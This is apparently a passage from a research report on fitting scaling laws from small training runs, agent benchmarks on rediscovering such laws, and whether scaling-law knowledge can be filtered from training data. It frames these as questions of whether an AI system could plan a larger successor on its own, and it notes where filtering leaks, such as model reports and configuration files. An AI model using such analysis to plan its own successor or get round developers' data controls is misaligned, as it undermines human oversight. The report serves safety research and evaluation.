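A training run gives an accurate point for a scaling law only if it reaches the lowest loss possible for its model size and data, and few small runs do. Most of the effort in a small scaling experiment therefore goes into finding good hyperparameters. Once these are tuned well enough, a law fitted to models of 34 million parameters or fewer also holds for a model eight times as large, but the same small models give much weaker evidence about one 30,000 times as large.

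### The procedure

The planner first chooses a series of model sizes, each perhaps twice the last, so that the points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. At each size, it trains models on several amounts of text, trying many hyperparameter settings for each amount. It keeps the lowest loss for each combination of size and text, then searches for the five constants that bring the formula's predictions closest to those losses. Finally, it trains a model larger than any used in the fit and compares its loss with the formula's prediction.

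*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most reported no meaningful check of their scaling law.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, as summarised in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), found that forecasts are usually most accurate when the models used to fit the law are close in size to the target model. But several small models can be more useful than one large model, because results vary with the random numbers used to start training.

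Checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, give more data for the same compute. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that including them greatly improves the fit, but Li and colleagues found the benefit unreliable. One problem is that a checkpoint is saved while the learning rate is still high, so its loss is higher than that of a finished run of the same length. To correct for this, Lourie and colleagues saved eight checkpoints from each run and trained each one a little longer while lowering the learning rate almost to zero. That step cut the mean squared error of their forecast for the largest model by 98 per cent.

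### How much tuning the law needs

Lourie and colleagues fitted their law to models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models of 67 and 134 million to check their choices along the way, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. At each size they drew random configurations, each a complete set of values for seven hyperparameters. The result depended mostly on how many configurations they tried:

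| Configurations at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too much noise to estimate a law |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Their full search covered more than 800 configurations at each of the four small sizes. The law they fitted to those results predicted the best losses of the 268-million-parameter model with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Other choices, such as how to count parameters, mattered less. The team tried six ways of counting them and got a reasonable law each time.

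An AI that had never heard of scaling laws might give up after 16 configurations, because it would see scattered points and could reasonably conclude that there was no pattern. Lourie and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they advise treating a missing law as a sign of a problem with the hyperparameters, the model or the code. The AI would need a reason to keep searching, which the theories in the previous section could provide. It could search without expert knowledge of good settings, since the team drew learning rates from anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.1.

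### Why small models are harder to tune

Good configurations are rarer for small models. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A planner therefore needs to try about four times as many random configurations with the smaller model to have the same chance of getting that close.

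The difference is larger when the planner needs more precision, and 0.1 bits is more than twenty times the typical error of the final law. Near the best configuration, the loss rises steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. The number of steep directions is the effective number of hyperparameters. It falls from about two in the smallest models to one in larger ones, even though the planner still sets seven values.

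With two steep directions, the share of configurations within a given distance of the best loss shrinks in proportion to that distance. With one, it shrinks only as the square root. Cutting the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 bits therefore leaves about 0.8 per cent of configurations at 4 million parameters and about 9 per cent at 134 million. Ignoring random variation between runs, these are the chances of finding at least one:

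| Configurations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 31% |
| 16 | 12% | 77% |
| 64 | 40% | over 99% |
| 256 | 87% | almost 100% |

This rough calculation agrees with the experiment, in which the law became accurate between 64 and 256 configurations. Nobody has fully explained why the effective number falls. Lourie and colleagues suggest the pattern might change under conversion rules such as μP. They also tried to predict how the whole bowl changes with size but did not succeed consistently, so they recommend tuning each size separately.

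### Recovering a known design choice

Lourie and colleagues tested whether small experiments could settle a real design question that had taken the field almost three years, which was where to place a transformer's normalisation layers. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The original 2017 design placed them after each block of computation (post-norm). In 2018 researchers tried placing them before each block (pre-norm), which made training steadier. A 2019 study mostly favoured pre-norm but found post-norm better for translation between languages with plentiful data. A 2020 theoretical analysis largely settled the matter in favour of pre-norm.

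The team fitted one scaling law for pre-norm models and another for post-norm models at 4 and 34 million parameters, then tested both laws at 134 million. They tried 128 configurations at each size for pre-norm. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 at the two smaller sizes. Together, these runs used about as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model.

Lourie and colleagues found that pre-norm was easier to tune and reached lower losses for the same compute across the range they tested. In extrapolations beyond that range, pre-norm stayed ahead at every scale if both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each had its own. They trusted the comparison near the data and chose pre-norm, which the field had already adopted. A planner facing an open question would have to make the same judgement without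 knowing the answer.

### What the experiment costs

With 20 tokens for each parameter, a run takes 6 × N × 20N operations, or 120N². The cost therefore rises with the square of the model's size:

| Parameters | One run (FLOP) | 256 runs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.9 × 10^15 | 4.9 × 10^17 |
| 8 million | 7.7 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^18 |
| 17 million | 3.5 × 10^16 | 8.9 × 10^18 |
| 34 million | 1.4 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^19 |
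| Total | | 4.7 × 10^19 |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about two million times as much as all 1,024 of these runs.

Lourie and colleagues used more compute per configuration. Each main run used 32 tokens per parameter, and the extra training for the eight checkpoints added 36. At 68 tokens per parameter, training 256 configurations at each size takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still about 630,000 times less than 10^26.

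Testing on larger models took far more compute than fitting. The tests covered 128 configurations at 67 million parameters, 128 at 134 million and 64 at 268 million, and used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in total. A planner could use less, since larger models are easier to tune. Sixteen runs at 268 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

The time on a graphics processor is harder to estimate, because small models leave most of the chip idle. Lourie and colleagues used Nvidia A100 processors, which can perform up to 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in the usual number format. They report that their smallest models trained in under an hour. A run that took the full hour would have used less than 1 per cent of the chip's capacity, whereas a large, well-designed run might use 40 per cent. Those two rates give the following range for the fitting runs:

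| Training plan | At 40% of capacity | At 1% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | about 100 hours | about 4,200 hours |
| 68 tokens per parameter | about 350 hours | about 14,000 hours |

The true figures are probably well inside these ranges, because the 34-million-parameter models account for three quarters of the compute and keep the chip busier than the smallest models do. At $2.50 per chip-hour, all the runs in the table would cost between about $260 and $35,000. With eight chips, even the slowest case would take about two and a half months. The planner would also need little text, since the longest run uses about 1.4 billion tokens.

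Running fewer configurations at sizes where fewer hyperparameters matter might reduce the compute needed. In an example from the paper's appendix, 14 configurations at a size with one effective hyperparameter are as good as 100 at a size with two. If only one hyperparameter mattered at 17 and 34 million parameters, about 23 configurations at each of those sizes would match 256 at the smaller sizes, and the first total would fall from 4.7 × 10^19 to about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried such a plan.

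### Whether the law exists

The survey by Li and colleagues is the main evidence against trusting small experiments. Of the 51 papers it covers, 45 gave a numerical law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 shared their analysis code and 17 provided results or checkpoints that others could use. Poor reporting therefore causes much of the difficulty in reproducing scaling laws.

The team also refitted three collections of training runs, including one of their own with models from 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Changing the starting guesses for the constants, the fitting program or the learning rates often changed the fitted law. When they used the 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the optimal training set repeatedly came out as a single data point.

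Contrary to Lourie and colleagues, they recommend a fixed learning rate or a simple rule, because choosing the best rate separately for each model made the fit less stable than using one rate throughout. The rates they tested were at most about a factor of two apart, and they suspect that the true best rate fell between those steps, by a different amount for each model, which would have added noise. If so, the two findings are compatible, since a little tuning may leave more scatter than none, while trying hundreds of configurations across all the settings removes most of it.

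None of this casts much doubt on the law's existence. The refits give different constants, but in all of them loss falls with scale. Lourie and colleagues also correctly predicted the loss of models they had left out of the fit. With a few processors, a modest collection of text and enough tuning, a system could discover that loss falls predictably with scale.

### How well small runs fix the exponent

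The exponent is less certain, because the planner has to estimate it together with the irreducible loss. If the planner assumes a lower irreducible loss, a smaller exponent can fit the points almost as well.

Suppose the refitted Chinchilla formula held exactly, even for very small models. With 20 tokens per parameter, the loss would then be about 6.92 at 4 million parameters and 4.20 at 34 million. All four curves below pass through both points:

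| Assumed irreducible loss | Exponent for compute | Loss at 11.7 million parameters | Loss at 268 million parameters | Loss at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 (true value) | 0.178 | 5.30 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| 1.50 | 0.163 | 5.32 | 2.87 | 1.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.144 | 5.35 | 2.76 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.117 | 5.39 | 2.59 | 0.39 |

The first two curves differ by only 0.4 per cent at 11.7 million parameters, halfway between the two points. A planner with slightly noisy results could not tell them apart there, although their exponents differ by 8 per cent. At 268 million parameters the gap is almost 3 per cent, so an accurate test at that size would favour the first curve. The held-out run therefore gives the planner its best evidence about the exponent, as well as confirming the law.

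Real results show the same weakness. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The laws made similar predictions near the data, but their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. A planner should expect a small experiment to give an exponent good enough for rough comparisons between research and hardware, such as the one for the data project in an earlier section, but should not rely on the exponent's second decimal place.

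### How to split compute between parameters and data

The planner also needs to know how model size and data should grow together. The small experiments in the 2020 study gave a badly wrong answer, even though the curve fitted their results well.

The refits by Li and colleagues show that the recommended number of tokens per parameter can easily change with the choice of runs. When they included only runs with 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio for large budgets was below 18, and when they included only runs with 22 or more, it was above 22. Leaving out their models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the ratio considerably. This finding is narrower than the claim of general unreliability that Lourie and colleagues cite the survey to support.

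How the planner counts parameters matters more for deciding how to split compute between model size and data than for forecasting loss. All six counting methods that Lourie and colleagues tried gave a usable loss curve. When Li and colleagues left out the embedding parameters in one collection of runs, the recommended split changed substantially, and the difference grew with scale.

The planner needs quite an accurate exponent to extrapolate to much larger runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 700 million times as much compute as one run of the 34-million-parameter model. If the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.50 and the planner estimates C^0.55, it will make the final model 2.8 times too large. To stay within a factor of two of the best size, it has to know the exponent to within about 0.034.

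Very small models can meet that standard. When Pearce and Song counted every parameter, the exponent from their five tiny models was within about 0.02 of the refitted Chinchilla value. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, forcing parameters and data to grow at the same rate slightly improved the forecast for the largest model but gave slightly worse results in the checks at intermediate sizes, so equal growth is at least a reasonable guess.

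A planner could therefore recover a usable rule from small runs, as long as it counted all the parameters, tuned the training settings for each model size, and tried ratios of tokens to parameters on both sides of the best one. It could also tolerate some error in the rule, because the loss changes little near the best model size.

### Forecasting a much larger run

If the planner knew the irreducible loss, the distance of the extrapolation alone would add limited error. With four evenly spaced model sizes, the forecast is a weighted sum of the four measurements on a logarithmic scale. Lourie and colleagues show that the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for a model one step beyond the largest. For a trillion-parameter model, about 15 doublings beyond a largest small model of 34 million parameters, the same formula gives −4.7, −1.4, 1.9 and 5.2. A 1 per cent error in the reducible loss of that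 small model would then change the forecast by about 5 per cent.

The irreducible loss is a much greater problem. In the table of four curves, the first two forecasts for 10^26 FLOP differ by 0.28. Under the true formula, increasing compute ten-thousand-fold, from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, lowers the loss by slightly less than that.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this ambiguity in published results. Researchers usually fit the loss formula by starting a search from thousands of initial guesses and keeping the best curve it finds. For four sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one this method chose. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss.

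Some of that spread came from poor searching, since the chosen curves fitted between 2 and 180 per cent worse than the best possible curve. But better searching would not remove all of it, because on artificial data, two curves that both fitted within 1 per cent of the best possible still gave compute requirements that differed by a factor of 74.6.

These factors correspond to small differences in loss. With an exponent of 0.178, 14 times the compute removes about 37 per cent of the reducible loss, which is about 0.05 for a run of 10^24 FLOP. But the planner has to supply the compute, so a factor of 14 could decide whether it can train the successor at all. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a method for finding the full range of forecasts from curves that fit almost as well as the best one, which would at least keep the planner from mistaking one arbitrary curve for the answer.

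Even a perfect fit describes only one way of training. Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model, because the relationship between loss and ability depends on the training text. A planner comparing data recipes therefore could not simply choose the one with the lowest loss.

Small tests can also undervalue improvements that grow with scale, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets, roughly ten times the smallest advantage they measured in their experiments. Comparing slopes across several sizes can reveal such an improvement, but not one that starts to help only above the largest size tested.

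A planner with more hardware could scale up in steps instead of relying on one long extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues tested their law over a jump from 34 million to 268 million parameters, which multiplies compute by about 62. Five such jumps lead from the small runs to 10^26 FLOP, and the planner could correct its curve after each one. The last test before the final run would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the final run's compute but nearly three times the compute used to train Gopher. A large laboratory can pay for that test. A system limited to a few processors could rediscover the law and a rough rule for splitting compute, but it would have to guess how well a frontier-sized successor would perform.

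## Can AI agents rediscover scaling laws themselves?

Finding a scaling law takes little compute but requires well-designed experiments. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and act on the results, can already do part of this work. When given the results of many training runs, they usually find a formula that predicts the results of larger runs fairly well. They do much worse when they have to choose which runs to do. All the agents tested so far were probably trained on text about scaling laws, so the evidence on whether they could rediscover these laws is indirect.

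### Fitting a law to finished experiments

METR included a scaling-law task in RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven machine-learning research problems used to compare agents with human experts. Newer models have little room left to improve on the set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's logs, gives an average success of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages cover all seven problems, so they don't show how well either model did on the scaling-law task.

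Haowei Lin and colleagues built SLDBench, a benchmark for discovering scaling laws. In each of its 8 scenarios, an agent receives the results of finished experiments and has to find a law that predicts the results of larger ones. The same team's system, SLDAgent, revises both the formula and the program that fits it. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SLDAgent's laws extrapolated better than established human ones on the tasks tested. But SLDAgent's first formula was already a power law, which is the central idea that a system without the scaling literature would have to find for itself.

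### Paying for each result

Meng and colleagues extended the benchmark to 30 tasks and tested 8 agent systems on each task in two ways. In the passive version, the agent receives the results of all the smaller runs. In the active version, it receives a list of each run's settings and the amount the run would add to the agent's resource total, which is usually the compute the run took. The agent must request a result to see it. It can request results in batches, revise its formula after each batch and stop whenever it likes. The total has no limit, but the agent knows that it will be reported alongside its accuracy. No training takes place, because the results were recorded earlier.

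Both versions use the same hidden test runs, which are larger than anything in the catalogue. The score is R², which compares the law's errors with those from guessing the average test result every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the law) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

Suppose three large models have losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. If you guess their average, 2.2, for all three, the squared errors total 0.08. A law that predicts 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 has squared errors totaling 0.02, so its R² is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. A law that overestimates every loss by 0.3 has squared errors totaling 0.27, so its R² is about −2.4. A perfect law scores 1, and there is no lower limit. Even a score of 0 takes some skill, since the agent doesn't know the average of the hidden results.

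Each system attempted every task three times in each version. The table gives the median scores:

| Agent's model | R² with all results | R² when buying | Median share of full cost spent | Buying runs with R² of 0 or less, or no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17.8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21.5% | 21% |
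| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5.4% | 34% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% | 36% |

The systems scored almost equally when they were given all the results. When they had to buy results, their median scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, and Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from first place to seventh. Much of the loss came from runs that scored 0 or less or produced no score, whose share across all systems rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Agents that chose to buy the whole catalogue did about as well as when they received everything at the start, so buying in stages was not itself the problem.

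Spending more helped only up to a point. Failures tended to rise more in systems that spent less, but Opus 5.5 had the best median score after spending about 4 per cent of the full cost. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash spent almost the same share, but one scored more than twice as high as the other.

Luck also played a large part. R² changed sign between attempts on 20 to 47 per cent of the tasks, depending on the system. Counting only the best of its three attempts at each task, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a median of 0.758 when it buys results, about the same as its best-of-three median when it has all the results. A planner couldn't use this, because it wouldn't know which of its three forecasts was best until it had done the large run.

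### Why cheap purchases failed

The agents preferred cheap runs. Hy4-Preview typically bought 40 per cent of the catalogue for 3.4 per cent of the cost of the whole catalogue. But more small runs may not help distinguish between formulas whose predictions differ only for large models.

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro did very badly at predicting how many mistakes image models make when they label the parts of a picture, given the number of images (D) used to train them. The catalogue had 22 series of models, one for each combination of 11 network designs and two training methods. A natural formula for each series is E + A/D^α, which has three unknown constants.

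The agent obtained results from all eight available runs in each of four low-compute series and used them to judge the shape of the curve. In 14 other series, it obtained results from only two runs, which used 1.28 million and 3.07 million training images. Two points can't determine three constants, so the agent assumed that α was 0.05 in every series. The test models had trained on up to 3.07 billion images, a thousand times as many as the larger run used.

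At that distance, the assumed exponent largely determines the forecast. With α at 0.05, error falls 6.5 times as much from 3.07 million to 3.07 billion images as it does between the two purchased runs. With α at 0.5, it falls only 1.8 times as much. If the error drops by 0.02 between the purchased runs, the forecast is a further drop of 0.13 with α at 0.05 and 0.035 with α at 0.5. Any noise in the two results is multiplied in the same way.

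The agent's run scored −10.8, so its total squared error was almost 12 times what guessing the average would have given. Nearly all of that error (96 per cent) came from the 14 series with two runs each. The agent had spent 4.4 per cent of the full cost, close to Opus 5.5's usual share. Meng and colleagues note that a few larger runs in those series could have tested whether the exponent carried over.

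An agent can also miss whole regions of the catalogue. In a task about learning rates and batch sizes, Hy4-Preview obtained 51 results but none for two combinations of settings that appeared in the test, and that run scored −83.3.

Meng and colleagues tested what makes a low-compute set of runs useful by fitting one fixed power law to runs chosen by simple rules, without an agent. With 2 per cent of the compute needed for all the runs, choosing the runs that used the least compute from every series gave a median R² of −1.46. Starting with the runs that used the least and the most compute within the budget in each series raised it to about zero. Both rules used the same order of series, so the improvement came from covering a wider range of scales.

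Opus 5.5's purchases fit this lesson. When it bought in several batches, its first batch typically came from the cheapest fifth or so of each series, and its last batch came from further up the price range than any other system's. This is like checking a law on a larger model before relying on it. It may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did well on so little, but it is hard to be sure with only eight systems, which differ in many other ways.

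### Choosing experiments for a known formula

A planner that already knows the form of the law can leave the choice of experiments to a statistical program. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with a small set of runs that use little compute and fits the formula to them many times from different starting guesses. This usually gives several plausible sets of constants. For each possible next run, the program estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the large models that matter to the planner. It divides that reduction by the run's compute raised to the power 0.4 and chooses the run with the highest score. A run that uses 100 times as much compute therefore needs an expected reduction about 6.3 times as large to get the same score. The program favours runs that can distinguish between rival curves, as a test at 268 million parameters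 would for the four curves in the previous section.

The team tested the program on 65 laws in 8 kinds of task. The closest to ordinary pretraining was a nine-constant formula for loss in terms of parameters and data, with 404 past runs to choose from:

| Share of full cost | R² with the cheapest runs | R² with the program's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.89 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.93 |

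Using all 404 runs gave 0.91, slightly less than the program achieved at a tenth of the cost. This can happen when a formula is only approximately right, because many small runs can pull the fit away from the large ones.

Knowing the formula was not always enough. For laws that predict loss from learning rate and batch size as well as scale, which have about 20 constants on average, the program reached only 0.22 with 10 per cent of the full cost, and only 0.04 even with all the data. The program may also fail if the supplied formula is badly wrong, for example if performance jumps at a size that none of the small runs reach.

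These scores can't be compared directly with the agents' scores, because the tasks were different and Meng and colleagues deliberately kept difficult ones. But in both studies, choosing the cheapest runs was a poor strategy. The general method for avoiding this comes from statistics, where work on choosing experiments goes back to at least 1959. A system denied only the scaling literature could still know that method, but it wouldn't know which formula to use with it and would have to try several.

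### What the tested agents already knew

The SLDBench v2 agents had no internet access during the tests, but their models had presumably been trained on text about scaling laws. Some models may also have been trained on the hidden results, because the records came from public papers, code repositories and training logs.

The tasks gave the agents further help. The instructions told them to find one formula that would work for every series, so they knew there was something to find. People had already decided what to measure, since the catalogue listed quantities such as parameters, training data and compute. People had also done the training runs, whereas a system starting from nothing would have to do the tuning that takes up most of a small scaling experiment.

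In other ways, the benchmark was harder than rediscovering the basic law. Meng and colleagues had 60 suitable sets of records and kept only the 30 on which a standard power law scored 0.8 or less. Many of these concern test scores or image models rather than language models' pretraining loss, which is more regular. The agents also had only an hour for each attempt and could not propose new training runs. A system with its own processors could have trained a model at the size that would best distinguish between its candidate formulas.

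Opus 5.5's median of 0.57 shows that a current agent can often extract a useful law from a small part of the available evidence, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a system without the literature could do. The four best systems beat the standard power law, which scored 0.455 when fitted to the entire catalogue. However, the selected tasks were ones on which that law did badly, which made it easier to beat.

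### Experiments that withhold knowledge

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether agents can find a result they haven't been given. It took the code behind five machine-learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method. An agent using GPT-5 then had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to improve on the older methods that remained. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the original paper's method. GPT-5 is well behind current models, so the low success rate is weak evidence about what they could do. The agent also knew which field each missing method belonged to, and had only the last step left to find.

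The closest experiment to a test of rediscovery concerns classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something specific. They did this separately for 20 algorithms in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave each model a programming problem that needed the missing algorithm, let it run code, and gave it feedback after failed attempts.

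Without hints, the three models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. They recovered simpler algorithms more often. One model reinvented Dijkstra's algorithm in 56 per cent of its attempts, but no model reinvented Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. With step-by-step hints, together they recovered all 20.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat their success rates as approximate upper limits, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm. But unlearning can also damage other abilities, which would push the rates down. On a mathematics test, the largest model's score fell from 82 to an average of 68 per cent. With hints, the models could still write most of the programs, so damage probably doesn't explain all the failures.

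A scaling law should be easier to rediscover than Strassen's method in one respect. A series of well-tuned training runs shows directly that loss falls along a smooth curve, whereas experiments don't suggest the ingenious rearrangement that Strassen's method depends on. But the programming problems specified how fast the models' solution had to be, which implied that a solution existed. An agent that had never heard of scaling laws would have no such assurance to keep it searching.

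Another approach is to use a model that learned only from text written before the discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts pick a past breakthrough and give an AI system everything known before it and nothing learned later. Some models with early cutoffs already exist. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family trained on scientific and technical text, with one model for each year from 2013 to 2025. The 2016 model's training text predates the 2017 report of power laws in language, images and speech. However, these models learn to fill in missing words and can't plan or run experiments.

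An early cutoff would also remove too much. Training data that ended in 2016 would leave out the transformer, which dates from 2017, and most of the practical knowledge behind modern training. If a model trained on that data failed to find a scaling law, nobody could tell which gap was responsible.

### The missing test

To test this directly, researchers could train a capable model without the scaling literature, give it a small compute budget, and check its forecast against the results of a larger run it had not seen. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

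The test would need two models trained the same way on nearly the same text. The developer would filter the scaling literature out of one model's training data and remove an equal amount of unrelated text from the other's. Without the second model, the developer couldn't tell whether a failure by the first came from the missing literature or from a general lack of research ability.

The next step would be to check that the filtering had worked. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar check for models with historical cutoffs, using questions about 2,344 events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text has leaked in, but the check is informative only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff. For scaling laws, the developer could ask both models how many tokens a model of a given size needs, along with equally technical questions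 about unfiltered subjects. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) argues that a fair test of rediscovery must also remove paraphrases of the result and any facts from which it follows in a few steps. The paper is about unlearning and reports no experiment, but the same standard would apply to filtered data.

Each model would then receive a collection of text, working training code and about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is enough for the search over small models described in the previous section. It would have to plan a training run of 10^22 FLOP by choosing the number of parameters and tokens and forecasting the loss. That run would take 50 times the whole budget, so the model couldn't test its plan directly. The instructions should not suggest that loss follows a formula, though in a second set of attempts they could say that it does. If the filtered model succeeded only with that hint, it had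 mainly lacked a reason to look for a formula.

To score the plans, researchers could train perhaps five models of different sizes with 10^22 FLOP each. At $2.50 an hour for a chip running at 40 per cent of its capacity, these would cost about $280,000 in total, and the same five could be used to score every agent. R² would be a poor measure because loss changes so little near the best model size that even a small error could make R² sharply negative. More useful measures would be the error in the forecast loss and the amount of compute the agent's choice of model size would waste.

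Training the models is the expensive part. Zhao, Luo and colleagues used unlearning because they considered training a new model without the target algorithms prohibitively expensive. On the same assumptions about chips, a single training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $56 million, and the test needs two. Smaller models would be cheaper, but if they were too weak to carry out a research project even with the literature, we would learn nothing about the value of scaling laws from comparing them.

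## Could scaling-law knowledge be filtered out of training data?

The filtered model in that test would have to learn from text that doesn't describe scaling laws. A developer could probably remove most of the papers and textbook chapters on them, but brief mentions and the numbers behind the laws appear in far more places. Nobody appears to have published an attempt. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that removed dangerous biology or medicine from training data. Those experiments worked well, but a single formula may be harder to filter out than a whole field.

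### Where the knowledge sits

Research papers, textbooks and lecture notes give the fullest accounts, including the formula, its constants and how to fit it. Forum posts and news articles repeat the main ideas in plain language, often with a rule of thumb such as 20 tokens per parameter. Code contains some of this knowledge without explaining it. A configuration file that sets a model's size, batch size and number of training steps also fixes the number of tokens, so a reader can work out the ratio of tokens to parameters.

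Many mentions occur in papers about something else. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), which is about how models reason, says in its introduction that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute. *BDH-CQ* (2026), a report on a new network design, says the design follows transformer-like scaling laws from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) prints the whole loss formula, without values for its constants, in a review of earlier work.

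### Fitting a law to other people's models

A model report can give the law away without mentioning it. Such reports often state how many parameters a model has, how many tokens its developer used and how it scored on tests. The figures below are invented. The models in each family share a design and a source of text:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Test score | Right answers per wrong answer |
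|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | 30% | 0.43 |
| A, medium | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 50% | 1.00 |
| A, large | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 70% | 2.33 |
| B, small | 2 billion | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10^22 | 55% | 1.22 |
| B, large | 20 billion | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 74% | 2.85 |

The compute column comes from the 6ND rule. In family A, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the last column by 2.33, so a family A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP should give about 5.4 right answers for each wrong one, or a score of about 84 per cent. Family B has the same slope but does better with the same compute. To match B's small model, family A would need about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.9 times what B's model used. From these five lines, a reader can work out both the returns to compute and the compute-equivalent gain of B's methods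 over A's.

Ruan and colleagues did much the same with real models, without training any. They collected test scores for 77 open models from 21 families and calculated the training compute wherever developers had published model sizes and token counts. One measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Within each family, this measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). They also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent using a law fitted to weaker models, though they needed GPT-4's scores on simpler tests.

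A law of this kind predicts scores rather than loss. It also can't show how to split a budget if every model in a family was trained on the same number of tokens, as in family A. Ruan and colleagues accept that anyone optimising pretraining itself still needs to run a conventional scaling study.

A planner could instead copy what other developers did. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, reports training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. That is about 80 tokens per parameter, whereas the best ratio for the same compute budget is about 20 according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. A planner that copied the paper's ratio would make its model half the best size and need about 19 per cent more compute to make up for the mistake. Copying the heavily over-trained Llama 3 8B would be much worse, but a single line in an ordinary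 model report can still be enough for a reasonable plan.

### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of their models. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. The team trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and removed those that scored above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training the model.

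A filter for scaling laws could use the same design, with terms such as "scaling law", "power law", "exponent", "compute-optimal" and "Chinchilla". Filtering on keywords alone would remove a lot of unrelated text. Biologists use "scaling law" for the way an animal's metabolic rate grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. Physicists use it for the behaviour of materials near a phase change, such as when heated iron loses its magnetism. Statisticians fit power laws to earthquakes, city sizes and word frequencies, and "Chinchilla" would also match text about the rodent.

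A classifier that reads the surrounding text should avoid most of these mistakes, but the biology filter still made some odd ones. It removed an encyclopedia article about a 2020 basketball tournament, apparently because the organisers had cancelled it over Covid-19. It also removed a programmer's question about how to make compiled software harder to reverse-engineer. O'Brien and colleagues think their filters wrongly removed many documents, but they accepted this to miss as little dangerous material as possible.

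Some documents would be hard to classify even for an expert. The 1993 paper on learning curves by Cortes and colleagues is about recognising handwritten digits, but it explains how to forecast a large training run from small ones. A developer who removed it to keep a usable method out of the data would also have to consider removing other work on learning curves, which is an ordinary part of statistics. Even then, a system that could fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, as any scientist would want it to, would already have most of the method.

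### What filtering has achieved in biology and medicine

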